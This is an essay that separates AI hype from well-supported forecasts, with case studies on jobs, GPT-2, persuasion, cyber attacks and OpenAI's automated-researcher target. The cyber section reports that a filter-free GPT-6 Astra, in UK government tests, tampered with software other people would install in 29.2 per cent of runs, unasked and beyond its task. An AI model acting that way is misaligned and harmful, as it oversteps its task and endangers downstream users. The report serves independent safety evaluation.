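Expectations explain a good deal about the timing and direction of AI development. Chatbots that could pass professional exams arrived in 2023 rather than 2033 largely because a few companies believed in a formula and persuaded others to pay for the computers. This also largely explains why so much of the money went into language and so little into other branches of AI. Engineers who describe this history as a series of technical advances tend to leave out the role of expectations.

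To explain why the promise came true, sociologists need evidence from engineers about how results change as resources increase. Engineers had measured this curve for language models, but as far as anyone outside IBM could tell, no such curve existed for Watson's cancer advice.

People could have made that comparison at the time. To a sociologist, Facebook's promises about bots in 2016 and OpenAI's hopes for larger models in 2020 looked much alike, because each came from an ambitious company with powerful rivals and a story about the future of computing. But Facebook had no evidence that its bots would fail less often as it spent more, while OpenAI had published measurements of how well models predicted text across a very wide range of sizes. Those measurements didn't show that customers would want the result, but they were still a much better reason to believe a promise than anything Facebook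 had.

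## Criti-hype: critics who repeat promoters' claims

Businesses believed Facebook's promises about bots partly because they wanted them to be true, but people who dislike a company can be just as quick to believe its claims. If a company tells advertisers that it can change what people want, a critic may take this as an admission and warn the public. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this habit "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*.

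### Vinsel's complaint

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) summarises Vinsel's definition of criti-hype as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about a technology. In *The postman always rings twice*, Horning explains that Vinsel meant critics who accept entrepreneurs' claims that AI, driverless cars or cryptocurrencies will soon transform society, but present the transformation as a disaster.

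Two of Vinsel's examples concern social media. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary, former employees of technology companies warn that they helped build machines for manipulating people. Shoshana Zuboff, a business scholar, argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google and Facebook use data about people to predict and steer their behavior. Google and Facebook make much the same claim to advertisers when selling ads.

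The writer Cory Doctorow took up the term almost at once on his blog, Pluralistic (2021). He applied it to AI scientists who warn that their work will cause mass unemployment. Such warnings sound like confessions but also advertise the work. In a later Pluralistic post, he argued that the evidence for the power of targeted advertising is thin. For example, when Procter & Gamble cut $100 million a year from its online advertising, its sales didn't fall.

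Zuboff's case doesn't depend entirely on whether the advertising works. Doctorow thinks the real problem is monopoly, but security expert Schneier (2020) replies in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that surveillance and monopoly are both problems. A company that records everything you read has invaded your privacy even if its advertisements never get you to buy anything.

Vinsel thought criti-hype gives promoters free publicity from people who seem to have no reason to flatter them, and draws attention and research money away from harm that technology is already doing. He was hardest on fellow academics, some of whom he called "professional concern trolls of technoculture" because they follow the funding from one new technology to the next. The objection is older than the term. Audétat (2022) recalls in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that the philosopher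 Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists of nanotechnology in 2007 for making implausible machines look plausible by studying their consequences.

In 2024 Vinsel advised critics to "start where the pain is", that is, to begin with people's actual troubles and only then ask what part technology plays in them. In NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the education researcher Neil Selwyn describes a study that Vinsel holds up as a model, in which Julia Ticona recruited insecure workers in phone shops and petrol stations and learned how they used their phones to get by. Selwyn admits he has been tempted to attack software that reads pupils' emotions, although hardly any schools use it.

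This is good advice for choosing a research topic, but it only works for harm that has already happened. Vinsel gave business leaders similar advice in 2023 in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. He told them to focus on the present because futurists and analysts had forecast the effects of technology so badly. That was reasonable advice about effects, but it would have been less useful for capabilities, which most forecasters went on to underestimate.

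### Why gloomy stories spread

Audétat was speaking at a Swiss high school in 2017 when a boy of about 16 asked whether he had seen *WALL-E*, a film about a future in which machines do everything. The boy expected that future for himself, with useless schooling and no job. A few days earlier, a well-known French commentator had said on Swiss television that AI would wreck the pupils schools were teaching.

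Audétat attributes the success of such stories to competition for attention. People can follow only so many stories a day, and the supply has grown enormously, so anyone who wants money for a technology needs a striking story. In the 1990s and 2000s, promoters promised bright futures, such as an end to cancer or ageing, until these promises became implausible. Stories of "disruption" were then both more dramatic and more credible.

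Fearful predictions don't necessarily hurt a technology's funding. Audétat argues that officials and investors find a promise harder to ignore as it becomes more popular, and that fear makes it popular as effectively as hope does. He thinks alarm about jobs pushed governments to adopt AI strategies to avoid falling behind.

Audétat's evidence is suggestive. A 2014 Pew Research Center report, in which AI destroyed some jobs and created others, got almost no attention compared with much gloomier estimates. Other researchers examined about 200 reports on the future of work from 2013 to 2018 and found that two-thirds came from the last two years of that period. But Audétat had no measurements of how the stories spread, and he picked a few stories that support his explanation. He also claims that a fatal accident with a driverless Uber and the Cambridge Analytica scandal ended the excitement "almost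 overnight" in March 2018, but he gives no figures for the drop.

### The charge against warnings of catastrophe

Critics now use Vinsel's idea against people who warn that AI could kill everyone. Vice made the accusation in the title of a podcast episode, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a longer case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear extinction by AI both believe the technology is enormously powerful, and that both distract from what companies are doing with it now.

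An October 2026 essay in Prospect repeats the charge after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon had posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". According to the essay, journalists hardly questioned any of them because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, as saying that building regulations around "a future fantasy" would mean overlooking who really holds power.

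The complaint about journalists is fair. Being good at training models doesn't make someone good at estimating the chance of human extinction, and nobody has a track record on that question. But the essay also argues that the real objection is to the framing, not the probabilities. The framing is misleading if Hubinger's 10 per cent is far too high, but objecting to it is beside the point if that figure is about right.

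The people who give these warnings reply that the fear is much older than the companies. In 1951, when there was no AI product to sell, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The Prospect essay itself traces the current warnings to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many of those who warn have also given up money or influence to do it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want companies to stop building such systems, which is hard to explain as promotion.

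There is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured ordinary readers' opinions, so they don't test Vinsel's complaint about where research money goes.

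These replies make it hard to believe that the warnings are mainly marketing. They don't show that the warnings are correct, since someone can give up a fortune for a sincere but mistaken belief.

### What the charge can't show

A warning about AI usually combines a claim about what a system can do with a claim about the harm that would follow. It is criti-hype only if the evidence doesn't support the first claim. Suppose a power company boasts that its new reservoir holds fifty million tonnes of water, and villagers downstream repeat the figure when they object to the dam. They've fallen for the company's publicity only if the reservoir holds less than that, even though the figure came from the company.

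Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype must first show that the system lacks the capability the warning assumes, because it would be circular to use the label as evidence that the capability is missing.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* shows how to properly accuse a critic of repeating promoters' claims. In 2021 the American senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Such software tries to read feelings from faces, but psychologists who reviewed the research in 2019 found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to feelings. Merkley therefore credited the software with an ability it didn't have. His warning might have led to a ban at protests only, which would have left employers free to reject applicants because of bad readings and given them reason to believe that the product worked.

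The same test gives different answers for four well-known warnings about AI, and sometimes for the same warning in different years.

### Nearly half of all jobs

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a program on those labels and official job descriptions, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability was above 70 per cent.

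Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, and wrote that they were making no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. A Huffington Post headline then read "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". It turned a possibility into a certainty, extended an American figure to everyone and added a date. Audétat describes others who went further, some of them predicting the end of 99 per cent of jobs.

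The headline was criti-hype because no evidence supported it. The study is a milder case. Audétat objects that the study assumed that expected applications such as driverless cars would arrive and that algorithms don't make human errors. It also treated each occupation as a single unit. A 2016 OECD study instead examined the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

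By 2026 AI could do much of what Frey and Osborne had assumed, including driving a taxi and holding a conversation, although most firms still reported no effect on employment. But Frey and Osborne got the order of occupations wrong. They gave taxi drivers an 89 per cent probability of automation, and writers and applications software developers about 4 per cent each. Driverless taxis are still a tiny business, and people use AI most for programming.

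### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. The company said it was worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Journalists described the model as too dangerous to release. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked the coverage in a blog post called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*.

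OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy in August. GPT-2's writing became incoherent too easily to be much use to a propagandist, who could hire people to write better lies. OpenAI had some grounds for concern, because in one survey 72 per cent of readers found news articles by a medium-sized version credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. But the survey took place after the warning, and researchers had selected the model's best articles for it.

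The same warning was much better supported a few years later. Josh Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3 write articles based on real foreign propaganda. About 24 per cent of Americans who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47 per cent of those who read the original. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions after it received about 500 machine-written stories in a month.

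The feared effect on politics was slower to appear. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience from using them. Such campaigns had always had to attract readers as well as produce text.

### Changing people's minds

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and told clients that it could target voters according to their personalities. When this became a scandal in 2018, many people took the sales pitch as a description of what had happened. In Boing Boing (2020), Doctorow refused to believe in a "mind-control ray".

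He appears to have been right about Cambridge Analytica. Britain's data-protection regulator reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods, that its own staff had doubted its public claims, and that it hadn't worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. Audétat, a scholar of inflated promises, nevertheless repeats one by writing that the company's malpractice "played a role" in that referendum.

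Doctorow's other evidence is weaker. In 2010 Facebook ran a test on 61 million users to see whether a message could get more Americans to vote, and researchers credited the message with about 280,000 extra votes through its effect on users' friends. Doctorow puts the effect at 0.39 per cent and says that American elections aren't decided by such margins, but less than 0.3 percentage points separated the presidential candidates in Michigan in 2016 and in Georgia in 2020. A small effect could matter if a company aimed the message at one side's supporters, which Facebook's experiment didn't do.

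Later studies support a different version of the warning. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, Cambridge Analytica's supposed secret, made little difference. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of apparently factual information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

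By 2026 there was good evidence that software can persuade people better than experts can, a claim that had been unsupported in 2018. This doesn't vindicate the people who made it then, because they were describing a different technique that apparently didn't work. The claim is also still about capability, since a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot before it could persuade them, and the other side could use one too.

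### Breaking into computers

In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by 26 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, warned that over the next five years or so AI would make cyber attacks cheaper and more common, for instance by helping attackers find flaws in software. For some years this forecast looked too early. In May 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that several leading systems could solve simple hacking exercises meant for high-school students but struggled with those for university students.

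The institute's later results are very different. The share of apprentice-level tasks that models completed rose from about 10 per cent in early 2024 to about half in 2025. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the institute's results were ahead of the trend since 2024.

In September OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. The institute's tests provide evidence beyond this announcement, which could otherwise be dismissed as a boast. The institute had tested a version of Astra without OpenAI's usual filters, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra tampered with software that other people would install, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task.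 An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent. Because the filters were off, the figure shows what the model can do, and ordinary customers would find it harder to get the same behaviour.

In early 2024, the claim that AI could carry out serious attacks by itself went beyond the evidence, and "criti-hype" would have been a fair description of it. By late 2026, the claim was well supported. A critic who dismissed it in 2024 and didn't check later tests would have been wrong within about two years.

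### A company's interest in sounding dangerous

AI companies can gain from calling their models dangerous, because a model that could break through a bank's defences can presumably also help to strengthen them. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm a month after it announced GPT-2 with a warning about misuse, and Microsoft invested in the company in July 2019. There is no evidence that the warning brought in the money, though the publicity may have helped.

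A company's motive to impress investors makes its warnings about its own models weaker evidence of danger, but still some evidence. For example, a reader might think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If its maker would announce a danger 90 per cent of the time when it was real and 60 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real (0.9 / 0.6), and should raise the reader's estimate to 27 per cent. If an independent tester would report a danger 90 per cent of the time when it was real and only 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't, its report should raise the estimate from 20 to 69 per cent.

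The motive makes the company's word nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it was before the company spoke. The company's statement would be evidence against the danger only if companies were more likely to announce imaginary dangers than real ones. This is possible, since a company may boast that a harmless model is dangerous and keep quiet about one that could get it sued.

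Companies can also have a selfish reason to play down danger, since talk of it invites regulation and frightens customers. David Autor suspected that AI companies had softened their forecasts about jobs for that reason. If self-interest can explain both a company's alarm and its reassurance, it is little help in judging which is true.

A company gains more from saying that its product is too powerful than from saying that it's unreliable, so the first claim deserves more suspicion. IBM, for example, advertised Watson's powers but kept Watson's unsafe recommendations to internal slides. Astra's unrequested attacks were evidence of both power and unreliability, and that evidence came from a tester that had no model to sell, although it depends on companies such as OpenAI for early access.

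## How to tell hype from accurate anticipation

AI companies and their critics both have reasons to exaggerate, so knowing who gains from a claim is rarely enough to decide whether to believe it. Investors, students and officials also have to make decisions before they know whether the claim will prove correct. They need a test they can apply beforehand, and it has to start from a workable definition of hype.

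### What analysts mean by hype

Intemann judges hype against both the evidence and the audience. In her view, science communicators aim to be accurate, to be understood, to help people make predictions, to arouse interest and to build trust. Hype arouses interest at the expense of the other aims. She distinguishes hype from fraud like that of Theranos, a company that invented claims about its blood tests.

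One of Intemann's examples shows why the consequences of being wrong matter when judging whether a claim is hype. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found by accident that bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, damaged the eggs of her laboratory mice. She warned the public although there was little evidence that it harmed people, and the plastics industry called her an alarmist. Intemann suggests that the warning may have been reasonable because baby bottles contained the chemical. The drawback of this approach is that two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether a claim is hype, because they fear different mistakes.

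*Anthropomorphism in AI* (Placani, 2024) defines hype as misrepresenting and inflating what AI systems can do, especially by describing them as if they were human. In one study, health professionals rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to patients as empathetic, compared with less than 5 per cent of physicians'. Placani objects that a chatbot can't empathise. The ratings are still good evidence about the text, so on this definition the hype is in calling the chatbot empathetic, not in the study's result. The definition works well for claims about existing systems, but it misses forecasts that go far beyond the evidence without misdescribing any existing system.

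Thais defines hype more strictly, as any claim about AI's performance or abilities that lacks support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. Nearly every forecast would then be hype, since nobody can run an experiment on the AI of 2028. *The hype effect*, a study of how 622 Americans reacted to news videos about AI, instead defines hype as framing that exaggerates or amplifies. By that definition, a journalist who amplifies a well-supported claim is also hyping it.

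Many people use a simpler definition, that hype is whatever later disappoints. Even scholars slip into it. Caulfield, who writes about genetics, defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration but then treats promises that "cannot be fulfilled" as a sign that the hype continues. On the website AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's remark about radiologists and Amodei's about code as "Missed". That is a fair grade for a forecast, but a reader could easily mistake the list of misses for a list of hype.

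### Why the outcome can't decide it

Whether a claim had support and whether it came true are separate matters, which gives four possibilities.

| | Came true | Didn't come true |
|---|---|---|
| Supported when made | Accurate anticipation. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers forecast that larger models would predict text better. | Reasonable miss. Waymo planned to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026. |
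| Unsupported when made | Lucky hype. In 2016 Facebook said people would soon message software instead of phoning or using apps, and many later did ask software for things. | Plain hype. Musk promised a million robotaxis by 2020. |

Someone who judges forecasts only by their outcomes would call Waymo's target hype and clear Facebook of it. Even if an honest forecaster correctly gives ten events a 70 per cent chance each, about three won't happen, and those three forecasts would also be called hype.

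Outcomes become useful in large numbers. If someone was 90 per cent sure of each of twenty forecasts and only seven came true, that confidence can't have been justified. But this test requires a full list of forecasts, including the successes. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so every settled forecast in it is a failure, however good forecasters are. The AI Forecast Ledger includes successes, and by September 2026 one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Five forecasts are too few to show much, because even if each had a 50 per cent chance of coming true, there would be one success or none about 19 per cent of the time. The Ledger also selects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

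### Can anyone test the claim?

A test that works in advance has to start by identifying whether a claim is about a capability, a product or an effect, because evidence about a capability isn't evidence about the other two. Altman, for example, expected GPT-4 to disrupt the economy quickly, but people kept buying from the same companies. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes him blaming this on the economy's "inertia".

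Some claims can mislead because they fit more than one level. "AI will write 90 per cent of code" could describe what a model is able to write, what a tool reliably delivers or how programmers work. Listeners may act on the strongest of these readings when the speaker is defending only the weakest. It's safest to judge the reading that would justify the listener's decision.

The claim also needs a date and an agreed way to settle it, or no result could show it to be wrong. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe how AI's vocabulary makes claims harder to settle. In technical papers, a model's "reasoning" can mean that it writes intermediate text before its answer, while the public takes the word to mean thinking. A company can benefit from the second meaning and retreat to the first when someone objects. They call this "glosslighting" and think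 it can happen without any intention to deceive.

A forecast that gives a percentage may still be hard to judge. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's count for May was just over 80 per cent. Both figures could be correct if they measure different things, but a forecast of 90 per cent would have been right by Cherny's figure and wrong by Anthropic's.

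An exact date can also make a guess look like knowledge, while a careful forecaster who gives a wide range looks evasive. The claims easiest to settle, such as a predicted score on a particular benchmark, are often the least important.

### What supports the claim?

The evidence available at the time matters most because it separates the two rows of the table. It has to match the level of the claim and be strong enough for the decision at stake. A few good results on X-rays might justify a trial in one hospital, but not telling students to choose another profession.

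Hindsight makes old evidence look stronger or weaker than it was, so it's better to work from documents of the time. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a company may have unpublished results that support its claim, or results that undermine it, as Facebook had. An outsider can reasonably decline to believe a claim that the company has good reason to make.

Another check is to compare the claim with a simple extrapolation. If a score has risen by ten points a year, someone who forecasts ten more next year needs only a reason to think the trend will last. Someone who forecasts forty, or none, needs an additional reason. A forecaster who repeatedly beats the extrapolation probably understands something that the trend doesn't show.

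A forecast that extends a trend still depends on which trend people choose and how they translate it into a date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of AGI that extended the growth in computing power for training models. She could measure that trend, but she had to guess how much computing power AGI would need, and averaged five guesses, one of them based on the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions have held up, but her date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. That verdict on her date is still a judgement, since many experts in surveys give a date around 2050.

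Small differences between trends also grow over time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that OpenAI's version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI finds 14 points a year since late 2024. After three years, forecasts based on these rates would differ by 7.2 points. If METR's 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five points, the faster rate would predict a horizon about 2.7 times as long as the slower one (2^(7.2/5) ≈ 2.7).

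Independent measurement helps because companies choose which of their own results to publish and how to count them. A claim that hasn't been independently tested isn't necessarily false, because outside testers usually get new models late and depend on the companies for access. Their tests may also measure something easier than what a company claims, so a good score on short tasks doesn't confirm that a system can run a project.

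### Who is making the claim?

Most people can't examine the evidence, so they have to consider who is making the claim. A speaker's record of correct predictions supports a new claim only if those predictions were at the same level as the claim. Hanania makes this point in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* against people who say we should trust the industry's predictions because it has been right so often.

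Forecasting records are usually short, and even a careful one depends on how the scores are combined. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in February and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had forecast. They got that figure by averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and the median prediction was at 84 per cent. By July, new data had moved their main estimate to about 75 per cent.

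The last thing to consider is the speaker's stake. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded company leaders' talk of imminent AGI as marketing, and that such predictions helped justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A stake like this is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether a claim is accurate. Altman had the same stake when he was right about GPT-4's abilities and when he was wrong about its effects. People with a stake also tend to know the most about the technology, and critics have a stake too, because they have reputations to protect.

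Scoring a claim by adding up one point per criterion would be a mistake. An impressive record and no financial interest can't make up for a lack of evidence, and a salesman's financial interest doesn't weaken strong evidence. A claim with no date or test can't qualify as accurate anticipation, because no event could confirm it, but it can still be hype if people invest because of it.

### Five verdicts

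The table applies the test to five claims. It uses only what people knew when the speaker made each claim, except in the measurement column, which includes any later checks.

| Claim | Level | Date and test | Evidence and trend | Outside measurement | Record and stake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will beat radiologists, so stop training them | Capability, with an effect behind the advice | Five years, perhaps ten; "better" left undefined | Fast progress on photographs; almost nothing on hospitals' need for staff | Contests on photographs; none on a radiologist's whole job | Right about neural networks, no known record on employment; worked for Google | Reading scans: partly supported but overconfident. The advice: hype |
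| Facebook, 2016: bots will replace phone calls and apps | Product | Immediately; the share of requests that bots handle | Its best assistant needed people; no measured improvement to extend | None until a press report in 2017 | No successful bots yet; wanted businesses on Messenger | Hype |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning may be hitting a wall | Capability | Neither | Some weak results on truthfulness and reasoning, set against a strong trend | A few studies and one contest | Had suggested a wall in 2018; known as a critic | The cautious text: weakly supported. The title: unsupported |
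| OpenAI's researchers, 2020: larger models will predict text better | Capability | No date, but a formula that anyone with enough computers could test | Measurements across a very wide range of sizes | Other laboratories confirmed the pattern and corrected the advice on model size | Little record; employer needed investment | Accurate anticipation about text, but no support for claims about products or AGI |
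| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months | Product, shading into effect | Clear dates, but unclear whose code and how to count it | Rapidly improving test scores; no public trend in use that was nearly so steep | Benchmarks of skill, none of use | No scored record on use; sells a model for programmers | Direction: supported. Date: hype |

The verdict on Amodei's claim doesn't depend on the fact that he missed the date. If the whole industry had reached 90 per cent by September 2025, the public evidence in March would have been no better, and his claim would belong in the "lucky" cell of the earlier table.

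He later made a similar claim at Davos in January 2026, projecting that AI was six to twelve months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer. The six-month mark has passed. In OpenAI's latest figures, agents succeeded without help in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Those figures cover one company and a hard kind of code, but they make January 2027 look too early.

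Marcus overstated the limits of a method, a mistake that has no standard name. Like hype and alarmism, it left readers more confident than the evidence justified.

### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

Nobody yet knows how one of the most important current claims will turn out. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By late 2026, the following was known:

- TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman giving the date on a livestream on 28 October 2025. The Information attributes it to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, along with an earlier goal of a system as good as a research intern by September 2026.
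- At the time the goal meant a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.
- In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.
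- A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents' unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.
- People still have most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of those who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's programming agent.

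The date is clear, but descriptions of the goal have changed. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, understood it as a system that handles entire research projects by itself. A year later Fortune (2026) described a system that could also set its own research questions, while OpenAI wrote of a researcher working "under human supervision". A system could therefore meet OpenAI's description without meeting Fortune's.

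OpenAI declared its intern goal met on tasks of a few days, although its agents finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Both can be true, because an intern gets help and "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the agents succeed. But OpenAI could declare its 2028 goal met in the same way.

The trend gives some support. If the success rate on the longer tasks keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 88 per cent by March 2028. If the odds of success instead keep growing at the same rate (they rose by a factor of 3.6 in seven months), the success rate will reach 92 per cent by then. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, so both figures could be too high.

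Even a 92 per cent success rate on assigned tasks wouldn't make an agent a researcher. If a project consists of twenty such tasks and fails if any one of them does, the agent's chance of finishing it is 0.92^20, or about 19 per cent, unless it can notice and repair its own mistakes. Success rates on assigned tasks also don't measure how well an agent chooses questions worth asking, and OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents are still poor at this. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that OpenAI's figures on research activity don't independently establish faster scientific progress.

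A quick way to adjust Altman's target is to apply Todd's rule that company leaders' dates slip by a factor of one to three. Altman announced the March 2028 target 29 months in advance. Tripling that gives 87 months, so the rule's range is March 2028 to January 2033.

The count has to begin when the company first stated the date. OpenAI repeated the date in September 2026, with 18 months to go. If we counted from then, the range would end in March 2031, almost two years earlier than if we count from the first statement, though OpenAI had only repeated the date.

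The rule is too rough to deserve much weight. Todd drew it from a short and unusual period, and he stated it for promises of about six months, not 29. His remark that anyone who used it would have done "pretty well" isn't a probability, so we can't say how likely the date is to fall inside the range. The rule also doesn't account for promises that never come true. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress ran at 65 to 75 per cent of the pace in their own scenario. If OpenAI's progress runs at the same share of its planned pace, the system will arrive between January and July 2029. That range is narrower, but there's no particular reason why OpenAI's plans should slip by the same amount as another group's scenario.

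The company may also miss the date on purpose. It paused some training in the summer of 2026 for safety reasons, and it says it will slow down or stop again if it can't control what it builds. Such a delay would count as a failure on the outcome-based view, although it wouldn't show whether the target was technically realistic.

Altman said from the start that OpenAI might fail completely, so March 2028 is more a goal than a forecast. The goal is reasonable because agents are improving quickly at the kind of work it requires. On present evidence, it is hype to present March 2028 as the date when OpenAI will no longer need human researchers. The company has a large stake in people believing that claim, and no outsider has measured its progress towards the goal.

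### The same test for sceptics

Sceptical claims need the same evidence, and some lack it. In 2024 Thais, citing a source from 2019, wrote that only "a handful of prototype vehicles" had been tested on public roads and that safe driverless cars were not imminent. Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. Whether the cars were safe enough was still debatable, but the claim about prototypes was out of date and, by the paper's own definition, lacked empirical support. Thais's claim that image generators often misplaced objects was better supported, because several studies had tested it. But such a claim describes the systems of its time and shouldn't be repeated later without a new test.

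In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the sceptic Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the forecasts of people who fear AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock would need a list of their forecasts to support that. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who belong to the group he means, found most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 on pace. They graded their own predictions, but they published the results. Mock has a better case when he says such people failed to foresee how the American government would behave.

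Marcus's statement that companies have not yet delivered AGI is true, but the term is so vague that sceptics can avoid being proved wrong as easily as promoters can. Claims that AI will never do some particular task are easier to test, because a single success can prove them wrong. Hanania notes that such claims have a long record of failing.

Naam does much better in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because his claim is about a specific kind of work and we can test it with companies' own data. He predicts that the gap between real tasks and the published trends will keep widening. He gives no deadline, but it's easy to add one. If the 16-minute horizon he found at OpenAI doubled every four months, it would reach about two hours in a year. He should therefore expect OpenAI's figure for late 2027 to be well below that, provided the company keeps measuring the same way.

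A sceptic could also bet that OpenAI won't have an automated researcher by March 2028. The bet has a date, but like OpenAI's target it doesn't define "automated researcher", so both sides could claim to have won. The two sides could settle it by giving the system twenty unsolved research questions and no human help, then having outside experts judge its papers alongside human ones without knowing which were which. The two sides would have to agree beforehand how many of the system's papers must be good enough to publish.
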